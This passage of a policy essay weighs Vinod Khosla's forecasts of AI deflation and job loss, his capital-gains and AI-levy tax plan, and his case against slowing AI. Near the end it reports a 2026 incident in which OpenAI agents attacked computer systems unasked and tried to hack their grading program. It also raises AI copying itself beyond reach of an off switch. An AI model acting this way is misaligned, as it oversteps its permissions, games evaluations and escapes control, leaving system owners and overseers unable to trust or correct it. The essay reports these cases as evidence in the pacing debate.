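Lower prices also don't help people who have lost their whole income. In *Why AI May Drive Broad Deflationary Pressures*, Low (2024) accuses Khosla of promoting his own investments and scoffs at the idea that society will build a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs. Khosla's financial interest doesn't make his arithmetic wrong, but Low is right that the promised abundance depends on the safety net. Khosla accepts this in his essay, where he expects deflation to accompany higher consumption "if mechanisms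 like universal basic income (UBI) are adopted".

In February 2026, the financial newsletter Citrini Research published a "thought exercise" set in 2028 that described what could happen otherwise. In its scenario, companies replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, sales fall, and companies cut more jobs to protect their profits. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of US shares falls 38% from its peak. Citrini called the AI's output "ghost GDP" because machines don't buy anything. The Dow Jones share index fell more than 800 points on the Monday after the essay circulated, according to Lichtenberg.

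The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that demand for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and that productivity gains have historically expanded output and raised real incomes. The first point shows only that the spiral had not started. The second is stronger, because the money a company saves on wages goes to customers, owners or new investment, and most of it gets spent again. Total demand would collapse only if the people who gained spent much less than the people who lost, and if governments and central banks failed to make up the difference.

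That could still happen for a few years if layoffs came well before lower prices. Khosla expects this order. Lichtenberg reports that he told a Stanford event to expect five years of rising productivity and cost cutting, followed by a "deflationary decade". Debt would make the problem worse, because a family with a $300,000 mortgage would still owe $300,000 after prices and wages had fallen by 90%. The Federal Reserve could try to prevent this by creating money, in which case abundance would take the form of higher incomes instead of lower prices. Khosla doubts that monetary policy, which central banks have refined for small changes, could cope with one this large.

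There is little sign of AI deflation so far. Apollo's chief economist Torsten Slok could not find AI's effects in the data on employment, productivity or inflation (reported in Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts today’s 5-year-olds won’t ever need to get*). In October 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson argued that building AI infrastructure was pushing prices up (reported in Neely, 2026, *AI was sold as a deflation machine*). Prices could rise during a building boom and still fall later, so this counts more against the idea that deflation has begun than against Khosla's forecast for the 2030s.

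### Land, housing and status

Some things would stay expensive even if AI labor were free. When Khosla wrote on X about abundance in July 2026, one person replied that police officers, firefighters, doctors and nurses would not work "for free". Economists call a version of this problem *Baumol's cost disease*. When productivity and pay rise in some industries, employers elsewhere must raise pay to keep their staff, so services that still need people become relatively expensive. The effect would be weaker in Khosla's future, because millions of displaced workers would compete for the remaining jobs. Coey (2025) points out that it also weakens when people can switch to a cheap substitute, though he considers it "a stretch" to think computer code could replace houses.

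In the Fortune interview, Khosla called housing "the hardest problem", then moments later listed it among the things that would be "almost all free". He has a good answer for the building itself, which is that robots could do the construction. He also expects AI to help people discover more metals and other resources than they consume, and suspects there will be ten times more steel and much less need for it.

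Land is harder to make cheap. If a home costs $500,000, including $200,000 for the land, making construction 90% cheaper would lower the price to $230,000, though it would probably end up higher as buyers used their savings to outbid one another for good locations. A family that spends a third of a $100,000 annual budget on housing, half of it for land, pays about $17,000 a year for land alone, so it could not live the same way on $10,000 even if everything else were free.

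Better transport would help by putting more land within reach of jobs and schools. Khosla expects small self-driving vehicles to let city streets carry ten times as many passengers. Looser building rules would also help by allowing more homes on the same land, but they depend on local governments rather than AI.

Status goods are scarce by definition. Only a few families can own the best houses on a street or send their children to the most exclusive school, and the price depends on what rival buyers can pay. Khosla hopes people will care less about consumption as a mark of status, but he also expects them to strive for status, reputation and mastery, and to value handmade goods over merely useful ones. If they do, they will keep competing for money to buy the things AI can't multiply.

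## Khosla's policies: redistribute income and do not slow AI

Khosla wants the US to tax capital and AI more heavily and pay displaced workers from the proceeds, so that they share in the abundance he forecasts. He also opposes slowing AI down while governments prepare. The taxes he proposes would probably raise much less than he estimates, and most of the money would come too late for the disruption he expects from 2030.

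### From a basic income to a tax plan

In the 2024 Khosla Ventures essay, Khosla wrote that a universal basic income "may be the best equalizer". He thought 5% growth could pay for "transition funds" like Norway's oil fund, but he gave no amounts or tax rates. He also warned against drastic national action because nobody could predict the timing.

By March 2026 he wanted larger changes sooner. He told Fortune that from 2030 nobody earning less than $100,000 should pay federal income tax. To replace the lost revenue, the government would tax capital gains (profits from selling shares, property and other assets) at the same rates as wages. He now treated a basic income as one option among several, and admitted that his ideas had "plenty of flaws".

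One flaw in the exemption is that it gives nothing to a laid-off worker with no income, who already owes no income tax. About 40% of US households already pay none, according to a Tax Policy Center estimate in Gioino (2026), *Vinod Khosla thinks future presidential candidates should run on removing income tax*. A sharp cutoff would also cost a single worker about $13,000 in tax if a raise took her from just under $100,000 to just over it.

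In a Financial Times article in June, Khosla proposed that the new money go first to people whose jobs AI affects, to replace some of their lost pay. Any money left would refund the income tax of people earning under $75,000. He chose that group partly because it has about 75 million people, roughly as many as voted for Trump.

| Measure | Start | Khosla's figure | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
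| Tax capital gains as ordinary income | After 2028 | Raises $400 billion a year | About $2.4 trillion of gains a year |
| Refund income tax below $75,000 | After 2028 | Costs $75 billion a year | $1,000 per person |
| 20% levy on AI computing and robot labor | After 2030 | Raises $150–200 billion a year within five years | $750 billion to $1 trillion of taxable revenue |
| Near-free medical care, tutoring and legal aid | After 2030 | Costs a few dollars per citizen | Replaces about a tenth of household spending |
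| All revenue | Late 2030s | Approaches $1 trillion a year | About $3,700 per adult |

### What the taxes would raise

Khosla's $400 billion estimate is probably far too high. His change would raise the top federal rate on long-term gains from 23.8% to 40.8%, with both rates including a 3.8% tax on investment income. If investors sold as much as before, each $1 trillion of gains would bring in $408 billion instead of $238 billion, an increase of $170 billion. Raising an extra $400 billion would require about $2.4 trillion of gains a year, and even in 2021, a record year, Americans reported only about $2 trillion. Khosla may have counted the whole tax on $1 trillion of gains, although the government already collects more than half of it.

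Investors would also sell less, because they owe the tax only when they sell. If they sold 42% less, the higher rate would raise nothing extra. They can avoid the tax by holding an asset until they die, since their heirs owe tax only on later gains. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2021 that a top rate of 39.6% would reduce tax revenue by $33 billion over ten years. If Congress also ended the exemption for inherited gains, the two changes together would raise $113 billion, or about $11 billion a year.

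That estimate covered a plan for people with incomes above $1 million, so Khosla's version would raise somewhat more. The exemption for gains held until death matters more than the tax rate. According to a study that Gioino describes, US households accrued about $116 trillion in gains between 1954 and 2021 and reported less than a fifth of that on tax returns. Khosla would end some tax breaks for investors, but his article doesn't mention inherited gains.

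His $75 billion figure for the refund is closer, though probably too low. In 2022 the lower half of filers, who made less than about $50,000, paid around 3% of federal income tax, or a little over $60 billion. Everyone below $75,000 probably paid about twice that. Filers above roughly $100,000 paid about 87% of the total, so the March plan would have cost a little under $300 billion, far below Gioino's upper limit of $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion.

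The levy on AI has a different problem. If expertise became nearly free, the revenue being taxed would shrink. Suppose AI does work for $100 billion that people used to do for $1 trillion. A 20% levy would raise $20 billion, while Social Security and Medicare taxes on the lost wages would have raised about $150 billion. Khosla calls the levy a "corrective" for the loss of payroll, but it could make up only a small part of that loss if AI became as cheap as he expects.

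### Whether a trillion dollars would be enough

The US has about 270 million adults, so $1 trillion a year comes to about $3,700 each. That $1 trillion is about 7% of the $15 trillion in labor income that Khosla expects to mostly disappear. Giving every adult the $10,000 that he thinks may be ample by 2040 would cost $2.7 trillion.

Khosla's reply is that people will need less cash. He told a Washington conference that the way to deal with job losses was "increasing the minimum level of services", according to Munis (2026), in *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish*. Free doctors, tutors and lawyers would help, especially people without health insurance. But health care and education together are only about a tenth of the average US household's spending, while housing is about a third.

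He could also argue that if prices fell by 90%, $3,700 would buy what $37,000 buys today. But deflation on that scale would eliminate much of his plan's tax revenue. If a share doubles in real value while prices halve, its dollar price doesn't change, so its owner reports no gain and owes no tax. The Federal Reserve might prevent the deflation, but then $3,700 would buy only what it buys now.

A sovereign wealth fund would avoid part of this problem, because it would own shares in AI companies and collect their profits without waiting for anyone to sell. But it would have to be enormous. Norway's fund holds about $2 trillion for fewer than 6 million people, or roughly $350,000 each. A US fund that paid out 3% of its value each year would need $90 trillion to give every adult $10,000 annually, more than the US stock market was worth in 2025.

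Khosla doesn't explain how the government would get the shares. The government could buy them with revenue from the new taxes, but then it couldn't give that money to displaced workers. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*, OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper suggests that AI companies could provide some of the initial money.

### Objections to the plan

The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors low rates and broad tax bases, rejects the whole approach. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Bunn and Muresiano (2026) call forecasts of AI's effect on jobs "pure speculation" and point out that labor's share of national income has stayed roughly stable through a century of labor-saving machines. They wrote ten days before Khosla's June article appeared, so they were answering his earlier proposal and token taxes in general. (Tokens are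 the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

Employment data so far give them some support, but Congress could pass a law now that takes effect only if the jobs disappear. OpenAI's paper similarly suggests benefits that expand automatically when job losses from AI reach a set level.

Bunn and Muresiano also object that a tax on tokens or computing would have a narrow base and penalize companies for adopting new technology. The penalty would be small if Khosla is right about costs. If AI cut the price of a service from $100 to $10, the tax would raise it to $12, and customers would still use it. The narrow base is a bigger problem, because companies could move their computing abroad or relabel AI as ordinary software.

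Bunn and Muresiano's best objection concerns who would get the money. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, has reached few of the people it was meant for, partly because it is hard to prove that trade caused a particular layoff. Khosla's plan to pay people "whose employment is affected by AI" would have the same problem, especially as companies may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Bunn and Muresiano would improve ordinary unemployment insurance instead. That would get money to people faster, but most states pay benefits for at most 26 weeks. The limit would have to be much longer if the old jobs never came back.

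The people who own AI could also block redistribution. Khosla told Fortune that capitalism exists "by permission of democracy", and that voters will revoke that permission if capitalism leaves 80% of them behind. He is probably right that a tax cut for 75 million people would be popular. But popular taxes on the rich often fail. Lichtenberg notes that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen backed Trump after President Biden proposed taxing unrealized gains. Workers would also have less power than in the past, because a strike does little harm to a company that no longer needs them.

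Khosla opposes California's proposed one-time 5% tax on billionaires, which he says would drive entrepreneurs out of the state. This is consistent with his federal plan, because moving to Texas avoids a California tax but not a federal one. Senator Maria Cantwell, who shared the stage with him in Washington, was not persuaded by the federal plan and said Congress was "a little better at the near term".

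### The argument against slowing AI

In the essay, Khosla argues that falling behind China is a far greater danger than AI escaping human control. He calls treaties on AI "pointless" because nobody can verify them, and warns that if AI is delayed, people will die whom AI medicine could have saved. He wants much more public money for safety research and would eventually require off switches, but opposes aggressive regulation.

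Khosla argued mainly against a pause or strict rules. AI company employees made milder proposals in 2026. In July, 1,134 employees of leading companies asked the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted to be able to slow AI if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

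In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for slower gains in AI's abilities, with outside evaluators working inside each company, limits that companies in democratic countries would agree on, and an attempt to coordinate with China. In November, he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that includes a limit on how fast AI can build its own successors. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

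On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

Khosla does not appear to have responded publicly to any of these proposals. In March he said he agreed with the Trump administration's "aggressiveness on AI" and praised Altman's values. He wrote in the essay that there should be "no regulation before its time", so he could accept pacing without contradicting himself if he decided the time had come.

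Khosla has cited competition with China as a reason not to slow AI since at least May 2023, when he said China could "take many more risks, make many more errors", as Fortune (2023) reported. He compares the danger of runaway AI to that of an asteroid, which the world also lives with. But unlike the risk of an asteroid strike, the risk of an AI disaster could grow if AI is built faster. Beating China also helps only if the US can control what it builds.

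His stronger point is that the US may not have much of a lead to give up. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 topped coding leaderboards within a day of its release (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*). A 90-day wait would barely reduce a two-year lead but could use up a three-month one. Amodei hopes to protect the lead with controls on chip exports, though earlier controls may have pushed Chinese companies to make more of their own chips (Gordon, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*). Khosla blamed Kimi K3's success on US immigration policy, so he doesn't think the speed of US development is all that matters.

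On verification, Khosla contrasts AI with nuclear and biological weapons, "where their use is obvious". But arms treaties mostly limit what countries build. Biological weapons are also a poor example, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret program for almost two decades after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. Training the largest AI models takes big data centers, which are hard to hide, but finding a data center is much easier than telling from outside what its chips are computing.

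Evaluators inside companies would solve much of this problem in the US, but China would have to let them into its companies too. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that states would not expose their best software and hardware to inspection, and that nobody could punish a large country for cheating. A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu describes coordinating the pace of AI development as a trap that could turn American industry standards into rules for China. Khosla is therefore probably right that a binding treaty is a long way off. The lack of a treaty is a weaker objection to rules for American companies alone, although such rules would make the US more likely to lose its lead to China.

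Khosla asks whether to worry about a remote chance of AI killing 6 million people or the certainty of 6 million preventable child deaths a year. The figure for child deaths comes from research published in *The Lancet* more than 20 years ago. The United Nations estimates that about 4.8 million children under five died from all causes in 2023, so the number of preventable deaths must now be lower. If it were 3 million a year and AI doctors could save a tenth of those children, about 150,000 more children would die for every six months that AI doctors were delayed.

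That would be a terrible loss, but the pacing proposals would mostly delay stronger models, not the use of existing ones in clinics. They could delay new cures, and Amodei takes this seriously, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Khosla also understates the other side of his comparison. People who fear runaway AI worry that it could kill everyone, so reducing that risk by even 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 8 million lives. Opponents of pacing would dispute that it could reduce the risk by that much. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, considers the extinction risk "extremely small" and a slowdown unrealistic (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not everybody is going to pace themselves’*).

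Khosla's faith in safety research was easier to defend in 2024. Amodei agrees that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Amodei changed his mind partly because of a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. The agents worked together, whereas Khosla had argued that having many separate AIs would make it unlikely that they all turned on people at once.

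OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doesn't think the research has kept up either. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as writing that no lab had solved alignment (making AI do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed "for much longer". An off switch would help only if people noticed the problem in time and the AI had not copied itself elsewhere.

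Supporters of slowing AI development have commercial interests too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and argues that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. The most vocal opponent, Jensen Huang, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies are competing to buy. He told companies to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

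### Speed and the job transition

Khosla concedes in the essay that the speed of AI makes adjustment "a much harder problem". The US has about 160 million jobs, and AI that did 64% of the work would replace the equivalent of about 100 million. Spread over 25 years, that would be 4 million jobs a year, about as many as the Americans who turn 65 each year. Companies could make many of those cuts by not replacing people who retire, though young people would still need work. If the change took only five years, 20 million jobs would go each year, and most of the workers who lost them would be far from retirement.

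Slowing the most advanced models would not necessarily slow job losses as much, because employers are not yet making full use of the models they have. It would also delay some of the growth that Khosla wants to redistribute. But his timetable is a good argument for slowing down. He expects chaos from 2030 to 2040, while his AI levy would start after 2030 and take up to five years to reach $150–200 billion a year. The full $1 trillion would not arrive until the late 2030s, even if Congress passed everything he asks for.
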